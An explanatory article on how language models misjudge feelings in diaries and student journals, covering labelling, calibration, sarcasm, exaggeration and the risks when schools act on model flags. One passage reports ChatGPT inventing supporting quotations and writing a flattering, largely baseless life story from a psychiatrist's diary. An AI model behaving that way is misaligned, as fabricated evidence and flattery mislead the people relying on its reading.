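# How general-purpose language models misread emotionally sensitive personal writing, and what happens when schools and universities act on the reading

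## Personal writing, language models and institutional flags

Personal writing is writing about one's own life and feelings, such as diaries, journals and reflective coursework. A general-purpose language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can read a page of it and return a judgment about the writer's state of mind within seconds. Developers train these models on a very broad range of text and tune them to follow instructions. They don't build or validate the models for psychological assessment, but a student or university office can still ask them for an assessment.

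Researchers have begun to build systems that use language models to assess students' personal writing. *CS-Guide* (2025) describes one in which a model reads computer science students' weekly journals, and its answers lead to anything from a message to a referral. School monitoring software is older, and much of it uses keyword lists or purpose-built classifiers, so evidence about it does not apply to general-purpose models without further argument. The evidence is uneven on three separate questions: how often a model's judgment is wrong, in which direction it is wrong, and what happens to the student when an institution acts on it.

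### What sets personal writing apart

A person asking for help writes to someone else, so they pick out what that reader needs to know and try to put it clearly. *Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self‐Disclosure Across Different Confidants* defines self-disclosure as voluntarily sharing meaningful personal information, and points out that young people can get support from others only if they do this. A diary entry usually has no reader except the writer, or one trusted reader who already knows the background, so the writer has no reason to explain who Sam is, what happened on Tuesday or whether the last line was a joke.

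Privacy is much of the appeal of keeping a diary. *Children and young people's diary writing in 2022* (Clark and Riad, 2022) reports on a survey of more than 70,000 people aged 5 to 18 in the UK, of whom 29.7% kept a diary. Among the diary-keepers aged 8 and over, 64.2% said that writing helped them express their thoughts and feelings, and 33.4% said that it made them feel better when they were sad. One girl said she wrote in her diary "when I'm upset". Another liked it because "I can rant easily this way", and a third said she could write what she wanted about anyone because "no one can judge me".

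Habits like these skew the record. If someone writes mainly on bad days, a stranger who reads only their diary will think their life was worse than it was. The skew must vary a lot between writers, since many of the same children kept diaries to plan things or to have something to look back on. Goloviznina, Sergeev and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Why We Write Diaries?*, found a similar range of reasons in a very different population. They used language models to search 38,332 Russian diary entries from 1922 to 1929 for statements of why the writer kept a diary. The reasons fell into 13 groups, including preserving memories, overcoming boredom and emotional release. The researchers also warn that a diarist may want to distort what happened.

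Psychologists have studied emotional writing, which they call expressive writing, under controlled conditions since the 1980s. The review *Emotional and physical health benefits of expressive writing* (2005) describes the usual procedure, in which participants write for 15 to 20 minutes, on three to five occasions, about a traumatic experience or an important emotional issue. Researchers ask them to "really let go", promise confidentiality and tell them not to worry about spelling or grammar. A stranger who read the texts without knowing about these instructions might well be alarmed.

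People who write this way usually feel worse immediately afterwards than people who describe a room or their plans for the day, yet many of the studies find better health at later follow-up. The immediate rise in distress was unrelated to later health in the meta-analysis *Written emotional expression* (1998), and the 2005 review reports that the amount of negative emotion in the writing did not predict the benefit either. In one experiment, participants who wrote about imagined traumas also improved in physical health. The amount of negative emotion in a piece of writing is therefore a poor guide to how its writer will be doing in a few months. The 2005 review finds little support for the idea that venting itself produces the benefit, and in one study the writing harmed adult survivors of childhood abuse.

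In a small experiment reported in *Effects of Reappraisal and Self-Compassion Expressive Writing on Emotion Regulation*, Jacques and Alves (2025) measured this passing mood in 66 students who wrote for 15 minutes about a traumatic or stressful event. One group wrote about the event's good and bad consequences, the other about treating themselves with compassion. On a scale from 10 to 50, average negative mood rose from 12.3 to 19.7 in the first group and from 13.2 to 16.3 in the second. Scores on a standard anxiety questionnaire did not change between the start of the session and a month later. No group wrote about a neutral topic, so the experiment cannot show how much of the rise in negative mood came from the emotional content.

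Feelings can change more over years. Bernal Marcos, Zittoun and Gillespie (2023), in *Diaries as Technologies for Sense-making and Self-transformation in Times of Vulnerability*, analysed three public online diaries that each ran for more than twenty years. They treat diaries as tools that people use to rehearse fears and what-ifs before anything has happened, whereas other researchers tend to treat them as windows on the mind. One diarist, whom they call Ernest, wrote in 2017 that leaving his job would create "a tremendous vacuum". He retired, went through a crisis and a depression, and in 2020 called retirement one of the best things that had ever happened to him. Someone reading only the 2017 entry would have recognised a real fear, and trouble did follow, but they could not have told from the entry how it would end.

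Writing also lacks tone of voice. In the five experiments of *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), people tended to overestimate how well they could communicate over e-mail. A writer who means a line sarcastically "hears" the sarcasm and finds it hard to imagine a reader missing it. Diarists, unlike e-mail senders, are often not even trying to reach a reader. They can also understate what they felt. McCombie, Miguel Esponda and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative digital diary methods*, asked participants in two studies what keeping a diary for researchers had been like. One found difficult experiences harder to convey in writing than in a voice recording. Another wanted to record things as they happened, because later in the day "you probably would have calmed down".

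Misery in a diary can reflect real distress, not just a manner of writing. *How Do Adolescents Use Electronic Diaries?* examined entries by adolescents with depressive symptoms. The adolescents described their symptoms and wrote about being alone and cut off from others. Some knew what might help but didn't have the strength to do it.

Here is an invented entry from a student's journal:

> Third all-nighter this week, living the dream. Stats exam will kill me. Haven't really talked to anyone since Sunday but it's fine.

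It contains sarcasm, exaggeration and understatement.

### How a prompt turns a text into a label

People get a judgment from a general-purpose model by writing a prompt, which is the text the model receives. A prompt for this kind of work usually contains an instruction, often with a role for the model to play, followed by the permitted answers and the text to judge. Researchers call this few-shot prompting if the prompt includes a few texts with the right answers, and zero-shot prompting if it includes none. Neither requires further training of the model, so both are inexpensive. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of psychological uses, lists the smaller need for labelled data as the advantage, and prompt design, bias control and output calibration as the difficulties. Calibration means making the model's answers match how likely or how severe a problem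 really is.

The prompts in published research are short. The mental health prompt in *HALF* (2025), a fairness test for language models, opens with "You are a mental health specialist" and asks the model to look for signs of depression, anxiety or other disorders. The prompt in *Menta* (2025), which presents a small model meant to run on a user's own device, tells the model to evaluate a social media post as a psychologist and answer only with a number. Its few-shot version adds example posts with their categories. Some prompts also include examples of what the model should ignore, such as the hypothetical or already resolved worries in *CS-Guide*.

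Studies in this field often use social media posts. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) mentions posts and electronic medical records as sources that models search for signs of mental health conditions. Neither is much like a diary, because people write posts for an audience and clinicians write medical records.

The labels a prompt allows limit how a model can classify a text. *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026) prompts a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to return exactly one of four labels: Anxiety, Bipolar, Depression or SuicideWatch. This may be fine for a collection in which every text fits one of these labels. But if the same prompt were used on a journal entry about a dull week, the model would have no permitted way to answer that nothing is wrong.

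Other prompts call for a yes-or-no answer or a severity level. *Mental-R1* (2026) uses both, depending on the dataset, and its severity prompts refer to "the individual who made the following statement". The model therefore has to infer something about a person from a statement, and a one-word output doesn't show how reliable that inference was or how close the model came to a different answer.

A friend or a counsellor making that inference would have information that the model usually lacks. They know something of the writer's history, and perhaps that this writer calls every deadline a catastrophe. They may also have heard the writer's tone of voice. Ken, another of the diarists in the study by Bernal Marcos and colleagues, reread his old entries and found it reassuring that he had felt the same way before. A model that receives only the newest entry cannot make that comparison. Pasting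 the older entries into the prompt would probably help with history and habits of speech, but it would not supply the tone of voice or what happened after the newest entry.

### From text to intervention

The process that leads from a student's journal to an institution's response has up to five stages: text, reading, flag, review and intervention. The student writes the text. The model produces a reading of it, for instance that the writer is at moderate risk of depression. A flag is a label, often yes or no, that marks the text or its writer for attention. In a review, a person decides whether the flagged case needs a response. The intervention is that response, which can range from an email to a police visit or a forced leave.

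People can read personal writing, flag it and act on it without a model. In one of the two studies that McCombie and colleagues describe, 48 young people from London schools kept weekly diaries during the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers read the entries every week, and if one showed signs of distress, they first contacted the writer to check in, then offered support if necessary. The participants knew that researchers would read their entries, and the team had interviewed them at the start. An automated system can lack all of these features. The model has no earlier contact with the student to draw on, the official who acts may see only the flag, and an institution can omit human review altogether.

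A system of this kind can fail in two directions. A false positive is a flag on someone who does not have the condition that the system is looking for. A false negative is a missing flag on someone who does. To describe performance over many cases, researchers use proportions:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are correct.
- **Sensitivity**, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags.
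- **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged.

The Russian diaries are a harmless example, because the "condition" to be detected is only that an entry states why its writer keeps a diary. Goloviznina and colleagues ran three language models and a simple search for telltale word pairs on the same entries. Three annotators then checked all 460 entries that at least one method had picked, and judged that 170 of them did state a reason.

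| Method | Entries picked | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 108 | 83 | 77% | 49% |
| o1-mini | 71 | 48 | 68% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 290 | 140 | 48% | 82% |
| Word-pair search | 177 | 35 | 20% | 21% |

GPT-4o produced 25 false positives and missed 87 of the 170 entries. DeepSeek-V3 missed only 30 but produced 150 false positives. The recall figures are generous because they leave out entries that all four methods missed. More than half of DeepSeek-V3's picks were wrong, even though it correctly passed over about 99.6% of the entries without a stated purpose. That specificity figure assumes that the entries no method picked contained no stated purpose.

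Some of the errors would matter more in a student's journal. When a diarist mentioned somebody else's diary, a model could attribute that person's purpose to the diarist. A similar error with a student would be to mistake a friend's troubles for the writer's own. The results also depended heavily on the choice of model. The researchers tried three more models and rejected them because they selected too many entries, many of them wrongly. One of these, Qwen-2.5, selected 13,405 entries, about a third of the collection. All of these models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better, but the number of flags could still change a great deal when an institution switches models.

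Goloviznina and colleagues recommend GPT-4o where precision matters most, and DeepSeek-V3 where the aim is to find as many entries as possible for people to check by hand. Similar reasoning applies to students. An institution that follows a flag with a friendly email or a careful review can accept many false positives to miss fewer students in trouble. If the flag leads straight to a forced leave, a precision of 48% means that about half of the students sent home did not have the condition.

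## What counts as a correct reading of a writer's feelings

Precision and recall are meaningful only if someone knows the right answers. Three annotators could find them for the Russian diaries by rereading, because an entry either states a purpose or doesn't. A writer's feelings are harder to determine. Suppose a model reads the invented entry about the third all-nighter and returns "moderately depressed". To judge that reading, a researcher needs a reference label, which is an answer from a source other than the model. There are four common sources, and they can disagree about the same student on the same evening.

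### Four kinds of reference label

The student could say how they felt. Only the writer can label the feeling from having felt it, and only the writer knows everything the entry leaves out, but nobody else can check that label. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to upload 729 of their own posts and mark the emotions each one expressed. Many chose "neutral" for posts with plainly emotional wording. Some of the labels looked careless, but the researchers kept them because they could not verify what the writers had felt.

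A questionnaire asks everyone the same questions, so their answers can be compared. The PHQ-8, a common questionnaire for depression, covers eight symptoms over the past two weeks. Each symptom is scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more is a positive screen. The answers are still self-reported, and a positive screen is not a diagnosis. Because the score reflects two weeks, a student can have one very bad night and still score low.

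Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, used the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire to test small open models on transcripts of 189 spoken interviews. Lin ran every interview through 880 set-ups, which combined 11 models with various prompt wordings, answer formats and scoring rules. One participant had reported mild symptoms, with a total of 5, but half of the set-ups put that person over the threshold. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the participants accounted for 10.5%.

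Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were about equally good at ranking people who screened positive above people who didn't. But in a typical set-up Qwen would flag 24 people in 100 and Mistral 80, when about 30 had screened positive on the questionnaire. Without the questionnaire, nobody could have told which was closer. Even with it, the data can't show whether the models were picking up depression or post-traumatic stress, because their scores followed participants' symptoms of both about equally closely and the two were strongly correlated in this group. None of these models had more than 21 billion parameters or wrote out any reasoning first, so leading models may vary less.

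In a clinical interview, a trained person can ask follow-up questions and apply explicit criteria. The interview provides the best of the four labels for whether the student has a depressive disorder, though it won't reveal what they felt while writing on a particular night. Clinicians have not always agreed either. Lin recalls a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and reached different conclusions. Psychiatrists responded by adopting explicit criteria and structured interviews.

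Interviews take a lot of time, so researchers often ask other people to judge the text, and some just label a post by the forum it appeared in. Readers can show what a text conveys to a stranger, but they are much worse at identifying what the author would say they felt. Li and colleagues had six people label each post, three who shared the author's age group, gender and race and three who differed on at least two of these. On F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, the similar readers scored 0.32 and the others 0.28. Five language models from 2024 scored 0.40, which is better than either group of readers but still not good.

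Adding more readers may not make a reading much more accurate. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), which also compares readers' labels with authors' own, found that a majority vote among readers was little better than a single reader at classifying the author's emotion. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) reports close agreement between models and people who rate emotional material. But a model can agree with readers and still be wrong about the writer, if the readers are wrong too.

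### Hiding the writer's own word

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) present EXPRESS, the most detailed test of models against writers' own words. They collected Reddit posts in which people name their own feelings, usually with "I feel" or "I am" and an emotion word, and replaced that word with a blank. They skipped phrases such as "I feel he was sad", which describe someone else. The set has about 33,700 posts, averaging 259 words, with 251 different emotion words. The writers chose those words without a list to pick from or a researcher asking how they felt.

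Fourteen language models then had to fill in the blanks. Ten worked from a prompt, and the other four were small, older models originally trained to fill in missing words.

The simplest score is exact-word accuracy, the share of blanks in which the model put the very word that the writer had used. This is harsh, because "angry" counts as a complete failure if the writer wrote "furious". The researchers therefore also turned each word into a list of ten ones and zeros, called an emotion vector. The values come mostly from the word list that Mohammad and Turney (2011) published as the *NRC Emotion Lexicon*, for which crowd workers linked English words to eight basic emotions (anger, fear, anticipation, trust, surprise, sadness, joy and disgust) and to positive or negative sentiment. Vector accuracy is the share of blanks in which all ten values match. Shu and colleagues give "angry" and "furious"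 as a pair with the same vector, so this swap would fail on the exact word and pass on the vector. (Confusingly, the same pair also appears in their list of common vector errors.)

Vector accuracy is strict as well. Here is an invented case in which the writer's word has links to fear, sadness and negative sentiment, and the model's word has links only to fear and negative sentiment:

| | Fear | Sadness | Negative | The other seven |
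|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's word | 1 | 1 | 1 | all 0 |
| Model's word | 1 | 0 | 1 | all 0 |

Nine of the ten values match, but the model gets no credit, whereas F1 gives partial credit. Both of the 1s the model predicted are correct, so its precision is 1. It found two of the writer's three 1s, so its recall is 2/3, and its F1 is 0.8.

These are the scores for some of the models. "Similar examples" means the prompt included four similar posts with the writers' words filled in, and "step by step" means it included an instruction to reason before answering.

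| Model | Exact word | Vector | Vector, similar examples | Vector, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 39% | 44% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27% | 34% | 37% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 34% | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8% | 15% | 19% | 11% |
| RoBERTa (fills blanks) | 32% | 37% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4o's 39% understates its performance. Its average F1 was 0.71, against 0.32 for random vectors, so it was often close to the writer's word without matching it on every value. RoBERTa, a small model by today's standards at 125 million parameters, restored the exact word slightly more often than GPT-4o, so part of the score probably comes from just knowing which words people tend to write after "I feel".

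Similar examples helped all seven models tested with them. Step-by-step prompting lowered the scores of five and made little difference to GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model. Part of that drop occurred because the Gemma models gave a usable answer only 76% of the time on average with this prompt, down from 99.9%. Giving GPT-4o more text made almost no difference. Its vector accuracy was 40.6% on 1,000 full posts, which averaged 1,353 words, and 40.4% on excerpts about a quarter as long.

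The best models also overused "anxious", "overwhelmed", "frustrated", "ashamed", "grateful" and "relieved", while people wrote "happy", "scared", "sad" and "tired". Some of the common errors hardly matter, such as "grateful" for "thankful". Others tone the feeling down, such as "afraid" for "terrified". Replacing "restless" or "agitated" with "anxious" is more worrying in a school, because "anxious" can sound like a symptom. In one post, the writer had recently given up cannabis and didn't know what to do all day. The missing word was "bored", and the visible text mentioned boredom twice, but GPT-4o answered "anxious".

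### When experts prefer the model's word

All of these scores depend on the assumption that the writer's word is the right answer. To test it, Shu and colleagues took 213 posts for which GPT-4o, given similar examples, produced a different vector from the writer's. Three experts with doctorates in psychology read each post with both words, without knowing which word was the writer's. They could choose either word, both or neither.

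By majority vote, the experts chose the model's word 97 times and the writer's word 89 times. They accepted both words in 5 cases, and in the other 22 all three experts gave different answers. The model's lead is too small to mean much. If the majority had picked at random in the 186 cases where they chose one word, a gap at least this wide would appear more than half the time.

The experts also disagreed with each other a lot. They were unanimous on only 36.2% of the posts, and their kappa was 0.21. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

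kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. These experts scored about 0.2.

If specialists can't reliably tell the writer's word from GPT-4o's, many of the "errors" in EXPRESS were reasonable answers, and a score of 39% or 44% understates how sensible the model's readings were. Writers can also choose words loosely, so someone who types "happy" may have no objection to "grateful".

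But the experts, like the model, had only the post to go on. Their votes can show which word is more plausible for a person who writes such a post, but not what this writer felt. The reasons they gave also suggest that they were judging plausibility. They chose the writer's word mostly because it fitted other words in the post. When they preferred the model's word, they were more likely to say it was suitably specific or fitted a published definition of the emotion.

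One writer felt like a disappointment to their parents and inferior to their only friend. The missing word in their post was "numb", and GPT-4o answered "frustrated". An expert preferred "frustrated", reasoning that a person with so many other feelings couldn't be numb. But the writer used "numb" again at the end of the visible text. The expert may have had a point about what numbness is, but the writer chose the word twice, and it is hard to see how a stranger could know better from a few paragraphs.

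A plausible reading can therefore misrepresent what the writer felt, and it is probably harder to catch than an implausible one. A school official who checks a flag by reading the same journal entry is, like the experts, judging from the text, and may approve the label because it fits what is written there.

### Newer models and the strength of a feeling

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better on EXPRESS. Two studies from 2026 compare newer models with writers' own ratings of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how worked up the person is). Both studies use numerical scales, so their results can't be converted into EXPRESS percentages.

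Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, used GPT-5 to read short texts in which American service workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" The correlation between its estimates and the workers' own ratings was 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, where 1 would be a perfect match. The arousal result depended heavily on workers whose earlier texts and ratings the researchers could include in the prompt. In trials with another model, though, a person's own history helped only slightly more than examples from strangers. The models in early trials were also biased toward stronger ratings, so the researchers told them to pick the weakest value the text supported.

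*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to diary writing. Over two weeks, 19 people told a support program about events in their day and rated how they felt, in 1,093 sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same ratings from the words alone. For valence, the correlation between its estimates and people's own ratings was again 0.67, with an average error of 1.2 points on a nine-point scale. For arousal, the correlation was only 0.24, so the estimates accounted for about 6% of the variation in how worked up people said they were.

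Eight of the 19 interviewees said the program sometimes identified the right feeling but misjudged its strength. "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad," one said. Another found that it exaggerated her feelings, so she began to soften her wording. A student who knows that a model reads their journal might do the same, which would make the journal a worse record for everyone.

When a model's score for a text differs from the writer's own rating, the model isn't necessarily wrong. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) opens with a baseball fan who rates a day at the ballpark 10 and writes a comment that a model scores as 5. Overall, about two-thirds of the model's scores fell within one point of the fans' own ratings, but on average they were roughly a point lower. A fan who had a wonderful time may still use the comment box to complain about the parking, just as some people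 keep a diary mainly for their bad days.

### Who has authority over what a person feels

Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for the special standing of people's statements about their own minds. If a student says "I was only tired" and a model outputs "depressed", most people would believe the student, at least at first.

The main reason to use self-report is that the student has evidence nobody else has. They know what they meant, and they can say that a furious paragraph was only venting. The other labels also depend on self-report more than they seem to. A questionnaire is self-report with fixed questions, and a clinical interview consists largely of the person's answers. Anyone who rejected self-report altogether would lose most of the ways to show that a model had read the writing correctly.

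However, people sometimes don't know what to call a feeling. Fourteen of the 19 participants in the study by Quan and colleagues described cases in which the program had inferred a feeling or its cause from an account that didn't name it. One said it could do this even when she had no words for how she felt. If she was right, the program described her feelings better than she could have at the time. People also hide their feelings. A student who expects that an honest answer would force them to take leave has good reason to say everything is fine.

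It was still the participant without words who decided that the reading was correct. That kind of approval is less reliable than it looks. *I Shared 266 Pages of My Life with ChatGPT* describes how the psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, uploaded twelve years of his diary and asked for its themes. ChatGPT produced a flattering story of a man who moves from driven ambition to wisdom and acceptance. Insel took a full day to realise that this was nonsense. ChatGPT had invented the supporting quotations, and its summary left out the dull notes and worries about ageing that filled much of the diary. When he asked about 2014 and 2015 alone, he got essentially the same conclusion, a decade too early.

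This is a single anecdote about an unnamed version of ChatGPT, and Insel has business interests in AI for mental health. But if a psychiatrist can recognise himself for a day in a description that barely depends on what he wrote, a student could too. This is compatible with a larger-scale finding by Quan and colleagues that participants' ratings of how well the program understood them had almost no relation to the size of its errors on valence or arousal. Participants never saw the program's numerical estimates, so they were presumably judging the conversation.

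A word that the writer chose before seeing any model output, like the hidden words in EXPRESS, is therefore better evidence than the writer's later agreement with a model's reading. Writers have the most authority over what they feel now and what they meant by a sentence. They have less over why they feel that way, and less again over whether it amounts to a disorder, which depends on criteria they may never have read. If the student with the statistics exam says that "will kill me" was a joke, that should settle what the line meant, unless there is reason to think they are hiding something. It would not rule out depression, because the same student could still score 14 on the PHQ-8 that evening.

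## Sarcasm, jokes and exaggeration

The invented journal entry opens with two sentences that aren't literally true: "Third all-nighter this week, living the dream. Stats exam will kill me." Most people would gather that the student is having a bad week and dreads the exam. The words don't mean that, so the reader has to infer it from other information.

### How readers get past the literal words

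The first cue to sarcasm is often a clash between the words and the situation. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, give the example of someone who says they love getting stuck in traffic for hours. Hardly anyone does, so the listener infers that the speaker means the opposite. Sometimes only people who know the writer can see the clash. "Lovely dinner with Dad" could be sincere in one diary and bitter in another, and a stranger can't tell which.

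Linguists have found that speakers of several languages signal sarcasm with their voice, according to Gao's (2025) review, *Spoken in Jest, Detected in Earnest*. A friend also knows whether the speaker is usually sarcastic.

For exaggeration, psychologists have a mathematical account of the inference. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, build on a 2014 model by Kao and colleagues of what a listener does when a friend says that an electric kettle "cost $10,000". The listener weighs up every combination of a real price *s* and a feeling *a*, given the words *u*:

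L(s, a | u) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × Σ P(g) × S(u | s, a, g), summed over goals g

P(s) is how common that price is for a kettle, and P(a | s) is how likely a buyer is to be annoyed at that price. The speaker's goal *g* may be to convey the price, the annoyance or both. S is the probability that a speaker with that goal would choose those words. Kettles almost never cost $10,000, so P(s) nearly rules out the literal reading. But a speaker who only wants to convey annoyance can use a false number, as long as that price would annoy anybody. The listener therefore concludes that the kettle cost much less and that the friend thinks it was too expensive.

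The same reasoning works for the statistics exam. Exams don't kill people, so the reader takes the mention of death as an exaggeration of real dread. A single entry doesn't show how strong that dread is, because some students write this before every exam and others only in a panic. "Living the dream" is easier to interpret because the same sentence includes the all-nighters that contradict it. Tone of voice would add little there, but it could help a lot in judging the dread about the exam.

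### Different errors from different forms

A reader who takes sarcasm literally usually mistakes the feeling for its opposite. For example, they may read "Living the dream" as contentment and underestimate the writer's distress. A reader who takes exaggeration literally overestimates the feeling, because the words are stronger than what the writer feels.

Dark humour can lead a reader to overestimate or underestimate a writer's distress. According to *Having a Sense of Humor as a Virtue*, it often makes light of a person's own negative emotions about suffering rather than of its cause, so the pain in a dark joke can be real. Suppose a student writes, "Bought a five-year planner, which is optimistic of me." This might be a joke about never using planners, about failing the course or about not expecting to be alive in five years. A literal reader would conclude that the student bought a planner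 and feels optimistic. A reader who notices the joke would still have to guess which of the three the student meant.

The forms overlap in practice. *D-HUMOR* (2025), which presents a dataset of dark humour, lists sarcasm as one of its four main styles.

### How well models recognise sarcasm

Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, asked 33 people, most of them academics, to rate 100 short texts, 25 each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. Seven language models, one with two prompts, rated the same texts on three consecutive days in August 2024.

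The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but suits large groups of raters and numerical scales. Alpha was 0.95 for sentiment and 0.25 for sarcasm, both among the people and among the models. On a scale from 1 to 5, the people's average sarcasm rating was 3.75 and the models' was 3.89, but the two groups may have rated different sentences as sarcastic. GPT-4 rated the sentences as more sarcastic than people did, with an average of 4.36. Its sarcasm ratings of the same sentences also varied from day to day, while its sentiment ratings hardly changed.

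Part of the disagreement probably comes from the test. One of the "overly sarcastic" sentences was "You've really outdone yourself this time", which is ordinary praise if the person has just cooked a good dinner. Some models also rated nearly every sentence about 4, and alpha tends to be low when ratings vary little. The study also has no reference label from a writer, so it can measure agreement between raters but not their accuracy.

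*CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) gave models the missing context. Each of its 300 scenarios includes a short description of the situation, a line of speech and the relationship between speaker and listener. Models had to choose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. The reference label was the majority choice of three students, or a reviewer's decision if all three disagreed. In one scenario, a programmer has accidentally wiped out most of a day's work, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." All three students chose sadness as the teammate's main emotion.

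Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, averaged 15.2% accuracy on the sarcastic lines, where random guessing would get 12.5%. They did worse on sarcasm than on the other four kinds of indirect speech, though it was the kind on which the students agreed most. Telling the models to reason step by step barely changed their accuracy across the whole test.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Chun and colleagues counted unreadable answers as errors, and in the basic version of the test 37% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 28% of GPT-5-mini's were unreadable. But Llama 3.1 70B had no unreadable answers and still got only 18% of the sarcastic lines right. The labels are also debatable. Even on sarcasm, the students' agreement (kappa) was only 0.25, and "anger" would have been a defensible answer for the teammate.

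A model can recognise that a student is being sarcastic about all-nighters without identifying whether the student is amused, angry or worn out. Across the whole test, ten of the models' answers were just "sarcasm", which isn't an emotion, and the researchers converted them to "disgust".

Other tests measure only whether models can tell that a text is sarcastic. *Focus on What You Need* (2026) tests models on posts that combine images and text. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that CS-Guide uses to read students' journals, was right 61% of the time without special training. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can process images, caught 97% of the sarcastic posts, but only 59% of the posts it called sarcastic were. These figures and its overall accuracy of 71% imply that it called nearly half of the sincere posts sarcastic.

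That looks inconsistent with *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (2025), in which twelve models tended to favour literal readings unless the prompt directed them otherwise. The wording of the question may explain much of the difference, because asking "Is this sarcastic?" suggests that the text might be. The mental health prompts in published research usually ask for signs of a disorder and don't mention sarcasm, so literal readings may be the greater risk when a model screens a personal journal.

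Tone of voice doesn't yet solve the problem for models. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) tested models that can process speech as well as text. Without special training, the best of them reached an F1 of 63% on one dataset and 65% on another, below older systems built for the task. A smaller model trained specifically on sarcasm scored higher than both groups.

Model size alone may not help much either. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026), 211 undergraduates and several models rated one-line sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or how concerning each one was. The models' ratings matched the students' less closely for sarcastic and funny sentences than for plain or emotional ones. Google's Gemma models ranged from 9 to 31 billion parameters, but their patterns of ratings resembled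 the students' about equally closely.

These texts are isolated sentences, invented dialogue, recorded speech and posts written for an audience, none of which is much like a diary. A diary entry may be easier to interpret, because the sentences around a joke can explain it, or harder, because diarists seldom write for strangers. The tests also leave out the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

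### Taking exaggeration at face value

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the kettle problem and on similar statements about watches and laptops. The models' estimates of what these things cost, and of which prices people find expensive, correlated with people's at 0.78 or higher. But their interpretations of the speakers' claims tended to be literal, and the correlations with people's interpretations were between 0.37 and 0.53.

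The models therefore had the knowledge needed for the inference but didn't apply it as people do. When the researchers added one worked example of the reasoning to the prompt, the correlations rose to between 0.56 and 0.60.

In a second experiment, the prompt gave the real price as well as the speaker's claim, and the models estimated how likely the speaker was to find the item expensive. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini overestimated this likelihood, and GPT-4o-mini's estimates hardly differed between exaggerated and accurate claims. Claude overestimated it only for accurate claims. If something similar happens with journals, a model could correctly interpret the claim that the exam is lethal as exaggeration and still attribute too much dread to the student. However, these models are old, and annoyance about a price is very different from despair.

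### An early warning about small classifiers

Schoene, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues (2024), in *All Models are Wrong, But Some are Deadly*, tested three older systems on 3,977 tweets collected for a study of suicide-related language. Human annotators had categorised 165 of the tweets as humorous use. The systems were small language models fine-tuned to assign one emotion to a text. Unlike with general-purpose models, users could not explain the context in a prompt.

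The three systems agreed with the human labels less than would be expected by chance, with kappa between -0.05 and -0.13. For one humorous tweet that people had labelled "joy", the systems returned "surprise", "sadness" and "anger". One system also gave the label "joy" to a tweet expressing a wish to die.

The mismatch in labels made this result worse. Annotators marked 1,576 tweets, about 40%, as "neutral", but two of the three systems had no such label, so they got all of these wrong. The third had the same seven labels as the annotators and still scored -0.09. It labelled 1,547 tweets "surprise", while the annotators chose that label for 226.

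Some of these limits do not apply to general-purpose models. A prompt can allow "neutral" as an answer, describe the situation and ask whether a line might be a joke. The kappa values are therefore weak evidence of how a current model would read a journal. Sarcasm remains difficult in the newer tests, partly because people often disagree about what is sarcastic.

### When the joke is the disclosure

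A reader who has learned not to take jokes literally may start to dismiss them. This can be dangerous, because some people joke about feelings they find hard to state directly. *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok* describes a video with the heading "reasons why I'm still alive :)", followed by a black screen with no reasons on it. The smiley and the format present the empty list as a joke.

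*Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media* (Bye, Trevillion and colleagues, 2026) looked at 99 images that 20 young mental health patients in the UK had posted within a week of harming themselves. Nine of the images contained humour, and the researchers thought some of it drew attention away from the emotion underneath. The numbers are small, but they show that people can joke publicly in the same week that they harm themselves.

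Research on personality finds a weaker link over longer periods. *Influence of humor expression on suicidal ideation among adolescents* reviews earlier studies in which people who often joked at their own expense tended to have more depression and anxiety, while people who joked to amuse others or keep their spirits up tended to have less. These averages can't show whether a particular joke is a warning.

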